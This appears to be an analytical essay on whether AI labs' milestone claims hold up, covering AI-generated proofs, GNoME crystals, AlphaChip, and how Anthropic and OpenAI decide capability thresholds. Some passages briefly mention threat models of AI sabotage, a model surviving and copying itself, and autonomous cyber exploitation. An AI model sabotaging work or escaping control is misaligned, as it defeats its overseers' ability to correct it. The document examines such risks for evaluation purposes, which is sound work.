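OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated the argument in one, and the other two depended on that one. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs by October 10, and they consider such repairs normal for research at this level. The withdrawals and repairs affect about 2% of the manuscripts. This error rate is low, but the true rate is probably higher, because four days is very little time to read 722 papers.

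At that point, 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate. Nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, though checking a short statement shouldn't take long. Some of the rest depended on one another. For example, the release included a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof relied on two other new results from the release that outsiders hadn't confirmed.

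OpenAI's headline count of 372 problems includes partial solutions. OpenAI says the model fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved roughly 6%, or 9% if all 372 count as solved. These rates would have been very surprising a year earlier, and they are more informative than a list of successes. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems in August, all with Lean certificates, it was unclear how many others the model had tried. Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the problems it attempted.

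Lean certificates didn't prevent an argument about the August results either. Within days, Howlett reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that experts had accused OpenAI of misconduct. The proofs could still be correct even if the lab treated other mathematicians badly.

### Did OpenAI solve the Navier–Stokes problem?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official description gives four statements, and proving any one of them solves the problem.

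| Statement | What has to be proved | Outside force |
|---|---|---|
| A | A smooth start always leads to smooth motion, in unlimited space | None |
| B | The same, in space that repeats like wallpaper | None |
| C | Some smooth start and smooth force lead to a breakdown, in unlimited space | Allowed |
| D | The same, in repeating space | Allowed |

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof of statements C and D of the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force stirs it into a vortex that stretches as it shrinks and speeds up. About 10,000 AI agents were working together when they found the proof, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise the proof and check it in Lean.

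The outside force has to remain smooth, so the infinite speed must come from the equations rather than from pushing the fluid infinitely hard. Clay had also allowed the force 26 years earlier. OpenAI's result is therefore a clear and strict match.

The result left open whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force. Statements A and C can both be true, because a fluid might always behave well without a force and still blow up with one. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge published a heavily AI-assisted proof that a fluid can also blow up without a force, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). Their proof resolves the harder version of the problem, which answers the objection that the force made it too easy.

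Besides a solution, Clay's prize rules require publication in a suitable journal or similar outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the money. Clay may also need to decide what to do about AI. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* reports that after Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the prize rules predate AI. A forecasting question on whether anyone would solve Navier–Stokes in 2026 should resolve Yes, while one on whether Clay would award the prize that year should resolve No.

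Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported the result as real but controversial. The theorem is proved, and the controversy is about credit. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe frictionless fluids. OpenAI started work after hearing rumours that it later connected to the pair. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before it was public, and it recognises the pair's priority on their version of the Euler problem. But it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

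### How many famous problems has AI solved?

With so many announcements, it helps to start from a list of open problems instead. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked these problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months before December 2026, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

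Of the top 300 problems, 95 were resolved in 2026. AI systems, or people working with them, solved 88, and people working alone solved the other seven, according to an analysis quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026). Only about a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, so most of AI's successes didn't come from finding cases that break a conjecture.

These problems are also much less likely to turn out to have been solved already. The answer to an obscure Erdős question can go unnoticed in a forgotten paper because hardly anyone is looking for it. If thousands of papers describe a conjecture as open, somebody would probably have noticed an earlier solution.

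The 32% measures how many of the 100 problems were solved, not how often labs' announcements were correct. A lab that made ten false claims for every true one could still have contributed to it. The figure also counts all 100 problems equally, although papers may mention a problem often just because it is easy to state. Epoch AI, by contrast, asked mathematicians to sort its collection of open problems by significance, as *About FrontierMath* explains.

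### New crystals, or new materials?

Chemistry has no equivalent of Lean. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had found 2.2 million new crystals, including about 380,000 stable ones that could power future technologies. The company said the discovery was equal to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge.

GNoME uses a neural network to estimate the energy of a proposed arrangement of atoms, then checks promising candidates with a slower physics-based calculation. A crystal counts as stable if, according to these calculations, it couldn't lower its energy by turning into a combination of other known compounds. This criterion is standard, and there is little reason to doubt that the crystals on DeepMind's list met it.

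The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri argued in *Chemistry of Materials* in 2024 that the word "material" implies a use. GNoME's list gave compositions and structures but did not show that the compounds were useful. Thousands of the entries contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which makes them unlikely to be used in batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri examined the list and found scant evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

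DeepMind replied that it stood by all its claims and that scientists elsewhere had independently made hundreds of the predicted crystals. The original paper counted 736. This is good evidence that GNoME's calculations often describe real compounds, but weaker evidence that the list helps people find new ones, because chemists who made a crystal independently didn't need GNoME to find it.

DeepMind's announcement also featured the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The A-Lab mixed powders, heated them and used X-rays to identify the products. Its developers reported that it made 41 novel compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days. The targets were based on data from DeepMind and a public database.

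Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues examined the A-Lab's products and concluded that none was a new material. One of the main problems was disorder. The predictions gave each kind of atom its own fixed positions, but in a real sample two similar metals may be scattered at random over the same positions, and chemists often already know this disordered version. The ordered and disordered versions can have very similar X-ray patterns, and the A-Lab's software wasn't reliable enough to tell them apart.

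Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, accepted that a human could analyse the X-ray data better but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. That is a reasonable defence of the robots' performance, since they did choose recipes, run experiments and make compounds with little human help. It is a weaker defence of the claim that the compounds were new, which was the one that made the news.

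### AlphaChip

A dispute about engineering can be even harder to settle, because the company may own the evidence. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Google researchers described an AI, later named AlphaChip, that arranges the large blocks on a computer chip. It places one block at a time and learns from a score based on estimates of wire length and crowding. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat those of human experts on all the main measures.

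Outsiders couldn't repeat the comparison because it used Google's confidential chip designs. Andrew Kahng, a chip design expert who had written an enthusiastic commentary for *Nature*, led a team that rebuilt parts of the method and tested it on public designs. In 2023, they reported that an older technique and a commercial tool often did better than the method. *Nature* added a warning to the paper while it investigated, and Kahng retracted his commentary.

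Google's researchers answered that Kahng's team had skipped the pre-training, in which the AI practises on other chips, and used much less computing power. These objections are serious because Google's paper had presented learning from earlier chips as one of the method's main advantages. But Google didn't release a pre-trained model until 2024, so an outside team couldn't have downloaded one.

*Nature* removed its warning in September 2024 and published an addendum from the researchers. Google says it has used AlphaChip in several generations of its AI chips, for 10 blocks in one and 25 in a later one. Google spends so much on chips that it would be unlikely to keep using a tool that made them worse, so AlphaChip is probably useful to the company. But Google's use of AlphaChip doesn't show whether it beats the best alternatives. Critics and defenders still disagree, and nobody can find out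 without running all the tools on the same modern designs.

### Why proofs do better

| Announcement | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Weil: GPT-5 solved ten unsolved Erdős problems | No match, followed by a walk-back |
| OpenAI: six First Proof attempts are probably correct | Five held up and OpenAI withdrew one |
| OpenAI: Navier–Stokes solution | Strict match |
| OpenAI: proof of the local smoothing conjecture | Strict match |
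| DeepMind: 380,000 stable new materials | Strict match for calculated stability; cannot be judged for usefulness |
| A-Lab: 41 novel compounds | No match, if the critics are right |
| Google: AlphaChip equals or beats human experts | Cannot be judged by outsiders |

A formal proof contains everything needed to check it, so a lab will usually find a mistake before its critics do. The theorem's wording and the rules of logic are fixed, and for a famous conjecture, other people chose the wording long before the lab had a result.

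A lab that claims a new result has to show that nobody has published it before, and one forgotten paper is enough to disprove the claim. In chemistry, the lab also has to establish what it made, since two samples with similar X-ray patterns may be different compounds. Labs can reduce these risks by asking specialists before announcing a result, but Feng and colleagues did that and still had to revise their count afterwards.

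Usefulness takes longer to establish, and people can reasonably disagree about it even with all the facts. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes that he knows of no direct practical implications of any of OpenAI's October results. One of them is a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, which computers use to process sound and images, but the improvement is too small for him to expect anyone to use it soon. He also has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do all sorts of things with them, some of them practical. A lab that announced these results as useful might turn out to be right, but nobody could check the claim for years.

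## Do labs judge differently when crossing a threshold brings obligations?

When OpenAI announced its automated research intern, a generous reading of "intern" brought it no new obligations. Labs also judge whether their models have dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. If a lab concludes that a model does, it may have to delay a release, block some uses of the model or spend more on security.

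Labs set these obligations in documents called safety frameworks, and the levels of ability that trigger the obligations are called capability thresholds. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Labs usually write a threshold before they build the model it applies to, which is rare for AI milestone criteria.

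When crossing a threshold brings obligations, a lab has much more reason than usual to say that its model hasn't crossed it. But it still has some incentive to say the model has, because calling a model dangerously capable also tells customers that it is powerful.

### How Anthropic decides

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. A third threshold covers the automation of research, and a fourth covers AI systems so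 trusted that they could help cause a catastrophe through sabotage.

Anthropic's policy doesn't say which tests a model must pass to cross a threshold. It used to specify them in advance, but since October 2024 it has instead required an argument that a model is far enough below the threshold. Anthropic said that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed often. Those are good reasons, but the change leaves outsiders without a pass mark to check results against.

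Anthropic's own experts write a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of Anthropic's scaling policy, then make the decision. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally hear about it afterwards. They need to approve the report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models create much of the risk anyway.

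The policy requires an outside review only if a model crosses the research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. So when Anthropic decides that a model falls short of the threshold, it also decides that no outside review is required, although the trust can still ask for one.

Anthropic's older policy had a simple rule for unclear evidence. The company explained in May 2025 that it had to apply stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. The current version calls for a strong argument that the risk is under control and leaves more to decision-makers' judgment.

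### Acting without deciding

Anthropic first applied its stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They included more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model and filters to block help with weapons. Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on key tests, so Anthropic "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". But it hadn't determined that Opus 4 needed the safeguards, and said it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

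A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic treated as if it had. The safeguards are the same, but what Anthropic claimed about the model is very different.

OpenAI took a similar approach two months later. In June 2025, it had outlined preparations for models that might reach the "High" level for biology in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. When it launched ChatGPT agent in July, it took the precaution of treating the product as High, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

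OpenAI's next level up is "Critical". For cybersecurity, a model can reach it in either of two ways:

- It finds previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develops working attacks on them without human help.
- It devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level for cyber capabilities. It had concluded this the night before. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. According to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it told Axios it would slow development until it had the right safeguards.

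Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dropped the earlier doubt and said that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of developing attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke through the defences of a web browser and an operating system.

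Two systems aren't obviously "many". OpenAI may have tested more than it described, or it may have made the declaration out of caution while some doubt remained. Either way, the declaration was less burdensome in September than it would have been in August, because OpenAI had already done much of the work that a Critical model requires. It also judged its safeguards now good enough for release, and it launched Astra two days later. Access to the most advanced cyber capabilities was limited at first, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work.

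### Biology in 2026

Anthropic's doubts have lasted much longer. In September 2026, sixteen months after releasing Opus 4, Anthropic (2026) still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passed CB-1, its threshold for helping with known weapons. It therefore treats its recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, as having CB-1 capabilities. This is conservative, as Anthropic says, because the models get the corresponding safeguards whether or not they need them.

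Anthropic was firmer about CB-2. It concluded that Opus 5.5 did not cross this threshold, because experts who tested the model found that it struggled to produce original ideas and sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature after relying on abstracts. The model also made errors that people without the relevant expertise didn't notice.

Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 broader biology safeguards than the less capable Sonnet 5.5, though it judged both models to be between the same two thresholds. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* describes the same pattern with an earlier model and proposes adding official warning levels between the thresholds, which would make it easier to see why a lab had acted.

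In November, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed CB-2 either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes some of the evidence from the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. In two research exercises, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

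Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know what score would have changed it. If feasibility rose to 5 out of 10 with the next model, for example, readers could not tell whether that was enough to change the decision. He also doubted that this way of testing would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the previous model, reached a similar view. It agreed, from the public evidence, that the model probably fell short of CB-2. But Anthropic's decision depended heavily on the subjective judgments of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological findings, although it had given outsiders early access to study other risks.

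### Can the model do Anthropic's research?

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher at the company, and concluded that it could not. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out this capability with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

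The decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic relied on the survey because Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of the relevant tests for them to be informative. But even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all had answered no, as many as one in six of their colleagues might have answered yes.

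Anthropic dealt with some of the uncertainty by doing part of what the threshold would have required. It wrote a report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This resembles its precautionary approach to biology, except that here Anthropic said Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold.

The current research threshold is much higher. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress reaches double the fastest pace it sustained without much help from AI. In that case, automation must plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

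Anthropic now has better evidence than a survey on whether a model could replace its staff. It built a test from engineering problems that its employees had solved, and estimated that a model able to replace them would score 85%. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%, and that METR's outside testing was consistent with its conclusion. Anthropic chose the 85% figure itself, but readers can see how far below it the model scored.

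The evidence on speed is much closer to the threshold. Days before Mythos 5.2, METR published a central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, largely because of AI. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 didn't cross the threshold, and Mowshowitz strongly objected.

Anthropic could reply that METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole. METR also thought the true figure might be as low as 1.3. But it might equally be 3, so "we cannot rule it out" seems to describe the evidence better than "not crossed". Anthropic said something like that about known weapons. It may have had good reasons to treat research differently, but we would also expect this from a company that finds one set of obligations more burdensome than the other.

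### Changing the thresholds

Anthropic has revised several thresholds as its models approached them. In February 2026, it published a complete rewrite of the policy, two weeks after describing how hard it was to rule out that a model could automate entry-level research. The current version has no threshold for that capability, although it acknowledges that earlier or more measurable thresholds might be sensible.

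The July revision made the research threshold harder to cross in one situation. Suppose AI progress used to be 10 points a year on some scale, and would now have slowed to 5 without AI tools but remains at 10 with them. AI has doubled the pace, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic clarified that this wouldn't count, because progress might well continue at the same speed, and the threshold is meant to identify AI progress that accelerates itself. The reason is coherent, but the change also removes one situation in which Anthropic might have had to declare that it had crossed the threshold.

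The change to CB-2 is more troubling. Until May 26, 2026, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help threat actors" develop new weapons. Anthropic then changed it to require that a model substitute for scarce experts, "to better track the threat model of concern". *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the model that Anthropic released two days later, objected that the new threshold was strictly harder to cross. The new threshold assumes that a lack of top specialists is the only obstacle that matters. The commentary also pointed out that Anthropic called the change a revision in its policy but a clarification in the model's system card.

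In June, Anthropic judged that its new model did not cross CB-2, but the system card reproduced in *Claude Fable 5* called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which sounds a lot like the old threshold. The new threshold may describe the danger better, since a model can save a team weeks of reading without enabling the team to do anything new. But a record that lists only "CB-2 not crossed" would not show that the answer might have been different under the wording used a month earlier.

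Not every revision made a threshold easier to avoid. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. In October 2024, it stopped treating a model's ability to survive and copy itself independently as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, but kept it as a checkpoint that would prompt more testing.

The February rewrite also changed what follows from crossing a threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the company could deploy a model only if the model was sufficiently far below the thresholds or had the required safeguards. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful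 ones would set the pace.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, expected the move away from hard commitments to upset people. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. GovAI thought it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it wouldn't keep. Both points are reasonable, but a threshold that a lab can rewrite is weaker evidence than a fixed one. Lighter obligations might, though, make labs more willing to admit that a model has crossed a threshold.

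### Recording an undecided threshold

"We cannot rule it out" describes what a lab knows, and a lab could reasonably say it whether the chance of a crossing is 10% or 60%. Suppose labs say it about ten models, four of which really have the capability. The true rate is 40%, but counting every statement as a crossing would give 100%, and counting none would give 0%. Counting them all would also make cautious labs appear to have made six false claims, though they never said those models had the capability.

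These cases therefore need their own label, "undetermined", along with the date and any safeguards the lab applied. They differ from announcements that can't be judged for lack of a criterion, because the lab has a criterion but hasn't decided whether it has been met. If the lab later decides, the record should show both dates.

| Model and threshold | What the lab decided | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
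| Claude Opus 4, ASL-3 safeguards | Could not rule out the need | Undetermined |
| ChatGPT agent, High in biology | Treated as High | Undetermined |
| Astra, Critical in cybersecurity | Could not rule it out, then declared it | Undetermined from August 7, crossed from September 1, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, CB-1 | Treated as having the capability | Undetermined |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, CB-2 | Not crossed | Not crossed, under the May 2026 wording |
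| Claude Opus 4.6, entry-level research | Not crossed | Not crossed, mainly on a staff survey |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, automated research | Not crossed | Not crossed according to Anthropic, but disputed |

Only Astra's September 1 declaration counts as a milestone announcement. If we accept OpenAI's claim that the evidence covers "many" systems, it is a strict match, because the criterion was the same in August.

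Forecasting questions should also distinguish between a lab applying safeguards and a lab declaring a threshold crossed. A question on whether OpenAI would declare a model Critical by the end of August 2026 should resolve No, even though OpenAI had already slowed Astra's development as a precaution. A question on whether Anthropic will declare its research threshold crossed in 2027 should specify a version of the policy, because Anthropic changed the wording of that threshold in February, April and July 2026.

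## What base rate do the cases give, and how should it be applied?

No published study appears to measure how often labs' milestone announcements meet their criteria. In the closest work, Epoch AI found that the scores developers report on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, match independent runs, with some exceptions. For example, Anthropic claimed 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%. A score on a standard test is one of the easiest things for a lab to announce correctly, so the finding is a poor guide to claims such as "automated research intern".

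Lists of failures don't give a rate either. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* collects 44 predictions by 30 people, the earliest from 1950. It leaves out predictions that came true, so its success rate is zero by construction. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan answers "Of course not". That is sound advice for someone choosing a chatbot, but a forecaster needs a probability for the next claim.

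For now, the only option is to count individual cases.

### Twenty-four claims

Each row below is one claim by a lab, or by someone who speaks for it, that a system has reached a milestone. The table leaves out forecasts and statements that a lab couldn't rule out a dangerous capability, because the lab didn't claim success in either case. It also leaves out the A-Lab, because it belongs to a national laboratory.

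The verifier is whoever had checked the result by the time the lab announced it, since a forecaster can know that on the day. Checks by graders the lab chose count as self-grading, even those by the mathematicians who supported OpenAI's May 2026 result, although one of them was a known critic. The outcome describes the system the lab tested, which may differ from the one it released. If a lab's count of successes later shrank, the outcome is a narrowed match.

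| Claim | Criterion | Did the criterion come first? | Verifier | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2018: human parity in translation | No significant difference in ratings | No | Self-graded | Narrowed match |
| Google, 2021: AlphaChip equals or beats experts | Layout quality on Google's own chips | Unclear | Self-graded | Cannot be judged |
| OpenAI, 2023: GPT-4 passes the bar exam | Official pass mark | Yes | Outside test | Strict match |
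| OpenAI, 2023: GPT-4 is in the top 10% | Percentile among February test-takers | No | Self-graded | Narrowed match |
| Google DeepMind, 2023: 380,000 stable crystals | Standard energy calculation | Yes | Self-graded | Strict match |
| Google DeepMind, 2023: the crystals could power future technologies | None | No | None | Cannot be judged |
| OpenAI, 2024: o3 scores 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 | Score on hidden tasks | Yes | Outside test | Strict match |
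| OpenAI, 2024: o3 solves 25% of FrontierMath | Score on the problem set | Yes | Self-graded | Cannot be judged |
| Meta, 2025: Llama 4 Maverick is second on LMArena | Users' votes | Yes | Outside test | Strict match |
| OpenAI, 2025: Olympiad gold | 35 points | Yes | Self-graded | Strict match |
| Google DeepMind, 2025: Olympiad gold | 35 points | Yes | Outside test | Strict match |
| OpenAI's Weil, 2025: ten unsolved Erdős problems | No earlier solution exists | Yes | None | No match |
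| Anthropic's Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of code | Share of code at certain companies | No | Self-graded | Narrowed match |
| OpenAI, 2026: six First Proof answers are probably correct | Correct proofs | Yes, but the count shrank | Self-graded | Narrowed match |
| Google DeepMind, 2026: new solutions to Erdős problems | Correct and not already published | Yes, but the count shrank | Self-graded | Narrowed match |
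| OpenAI, 2026: disproof of an 80-year-old belief | The mathematical statement | Yes | Self-graded | Strict match |
| OpenAI, 2026: ten open problems (August) | The problems' statements | Yes | Formal proof | Strict match |
| OpenAI, 2026: Astra is Critical for cybersecurity | Preparedness Framework | Yes | Self-graded | Strict match |
| OpenAI, 2026: the "AGI era" | Charter's definition | Yes, but it is too vague | None | Cannot be judged |
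| OpenAI, 2026: Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | The benchmark's scoring rule | Yes | Outside test | Strict match |
| OpenAI, 2026: automated research intern | Well-defined tasks, some taking days | Partly | Self-graded | Narrowed match |
| OpenAI, 2026: Navier–Stokes solution | Clay's statements C and D | Yes | Formal proof | Strict match |
| OpenAI, 2026: 372 open problems (October) | Full or partial solutions | Partly | Self-graded | Narrowed match |
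| OpenAI, 2026: local smoothing conjecture | The 1991 conjecture | Yes | Formal proof | Strict match |

The cases consist of 12 strict matches, seven narrowed matches, one failure and four claims that nobody can judge. The success rate depends on how one counts the last three groups.

| Verifier | Strict, among judged claims | Strict or narrowed, among judged claims | Strict, among all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
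| Formal proof | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Outside test | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Self-graded | 4 of 11 (36%) | 11 of 11 | 4 of 13 (31%) |
| None | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| All | 12 of 20 (60%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |

Labs and their critics could truthfully cite different rates, because 95% of these claims met a criterion but only half met one that existed beforehand. The rate is 79% if we count narrowed matches as successes and keep the four unjudgeable claims in the total.

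The rate for each kind of verifier is more useful than the overall rate. Every claim that came with a formal proof or an outside test was a strict match, compared with about a third of self-graded ones. If the kind of verifier made no difference, there would be less than a 1% chance of finding all seven narrowed matches among the 11 self-graded claims. That calculation treats the claims as a random sample, which they aren't. It also doesn't show that outside testing makes labs more careful, because a claim that an outsider can test usually has an exact criterion already, while a lab that wants to announce a "research intern" has to invent one.

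A customer might require the claims about o3 and Llama 4 to hold for the released models, and the claims about translation and the top 10% to hold as most people understood them. By that standard, five outcomes would become failures. The strict rate would fall to 10 of 21, or 48%, and the record of outside tests would fall from five out of five to three out of five.

### What can 20 cases tell us?

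Even after three successes in three cases, the next attempt might fail. A simple way to account for this is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so that *s* successes in *n* cases give an estimate of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For three out of three, this is 4/5, or 80%. The formula is correct for someone who thought every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely before seeing the cases. The same assumption also gives a range with a 95% chance of containing the true rate.

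| Judged claims | Estimated strict rate | 95% interval | Estimate if one strict match became a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof, 3 of 3 | 80% | 40–99% | 60% |
| Outside test, 5 of 5 | 86% | 54–100% | 71% |
| Self-graded, 4 of 11 | 38% | 15–65% | 31% |
| No verifier, 0 of 1 | 33% | 1–84% | Not applicable |
| All, 12 of 20 | 59% | 38–78% | 55% |

Changing the code of one case moves the overall estimate by about five points and the estimate for formal proofs by 20 points. Several of the codes are debatable. OpenAI said only that its six First Proof answers were probably correct, so a generous coder could call five out of six a strict match, which would raise the self-graded estimate from 38% to 46%. A strict coder might say that ARC-AGI-3 has no complete criterion without a fixed harness, and call Astra's 99.9% a narrowed match.

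The base rate depends even more on what counts as a case. OpenAI's October release is one row in the table, but it covers 372 problems. If each problem had its own row, the rate would mostly reflect that one release. Adding more famous math problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis, would also raise the rate without adding evidence about research interns.

The formula also leaves out everything a forecaster knows apart from the count. For a computer-checked proof of a famous conjecture, 80% is clearly too low because Lean has already checked the reasoning, and a forecaster could reasonably go above 95%. For a self-graded claim about how much work an AI can do, a forecaster has no comparable reason to move far from 38%.

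Even much larger records can shift noticeably in a year. The State of AI Report's strict success rate was 53% in July 2026, before the ten newest grades lowered it to 48%.

### Which claims do people remember?

The claims in the table, like the lab leaders' forecasts, are mostly famous, so their success rate may differ from the rate among all announcements.

Suppose someone has collected 8 announcements that met their criteria and 12 that failed, an apparent success rate of 40%. Suppose also that, because failures cause arguments, the collector was three times as likely to hear about a failure as about a success, hearing about 30% of failures and 10% of successes. Then there were 80 successes and 40 failures in total, and the true success rate is 67%.

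The corrected odds of success are the observed odds multiplied by how many times more noticeable failures are than successes. The result depends heavily on that number, which nobody has measured. If failures were only 1.5 times as noticeable, the corrected success rate in this example would be 50%.

Selection can also favor successes. A false claim about an obscure benchmark may go unnoticed because hardly anyone repeats the test, while a solution to a Millennium Prize problem is news around the world. Scientific publishing has a similar bias. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (2024) explains that small samples make a model's measured accuracy vary a lot by chance, and that researchers publish new methods largely because the measured accuracy is high. Published results therefore include too many that were high by chance.

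The real table has 12 strict matches and 8 judged claims that fell short. If claims that fall short are three times as noticeable as strict matches, the corrected rate is 82%. If strict matches are three times as noticeable, it is 33%. Both multipliers are guesses, but either could be right, and the range between the two rates is wider than the statistical interval of 38–78%. Collecting more famous cases wouldn't narrow that range.

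A better study would choose its cases before anyone knew the outcomes. For example, it could take every capability claim in the launch posts of five labs in one year, archive each post with the criteria that existed that day, and grade all the claims two years later. Even 50 cases chosen this way would be more informative than several hundred chosen because people remembered them.

### Which cases resemble the next one?

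For a new self-graded claim by OpenAI about automating its own research, several reference classes seem reasonable.

| Reference class | Strict, among judged claims | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All claims by OpenAI | 9 of 14 | 63% |
| All claims in the table | 12 of 20 | 59% |
| Self-graded claims by OpenAI | 3 of 7 | 44% |
| All self-graded claims | 4 of 11 | 38% |
| Claims that AI does a lab's own work | 0 of 2 | 25% |

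OpenAI's overall record is the worst guide of these, even though it contains more cases than most. It looks good because the company has proved many theorems, which have little in common with an automated researcher. The last class is the most similar, but it contains only the research intern and Amodei's claim about code, so most of its 25% comes from the imaginary cases that the formula adds. The class of all self-graded claims seems a reasonable compromise, and the estimates around it suggest a starting range of 25% to 45%.

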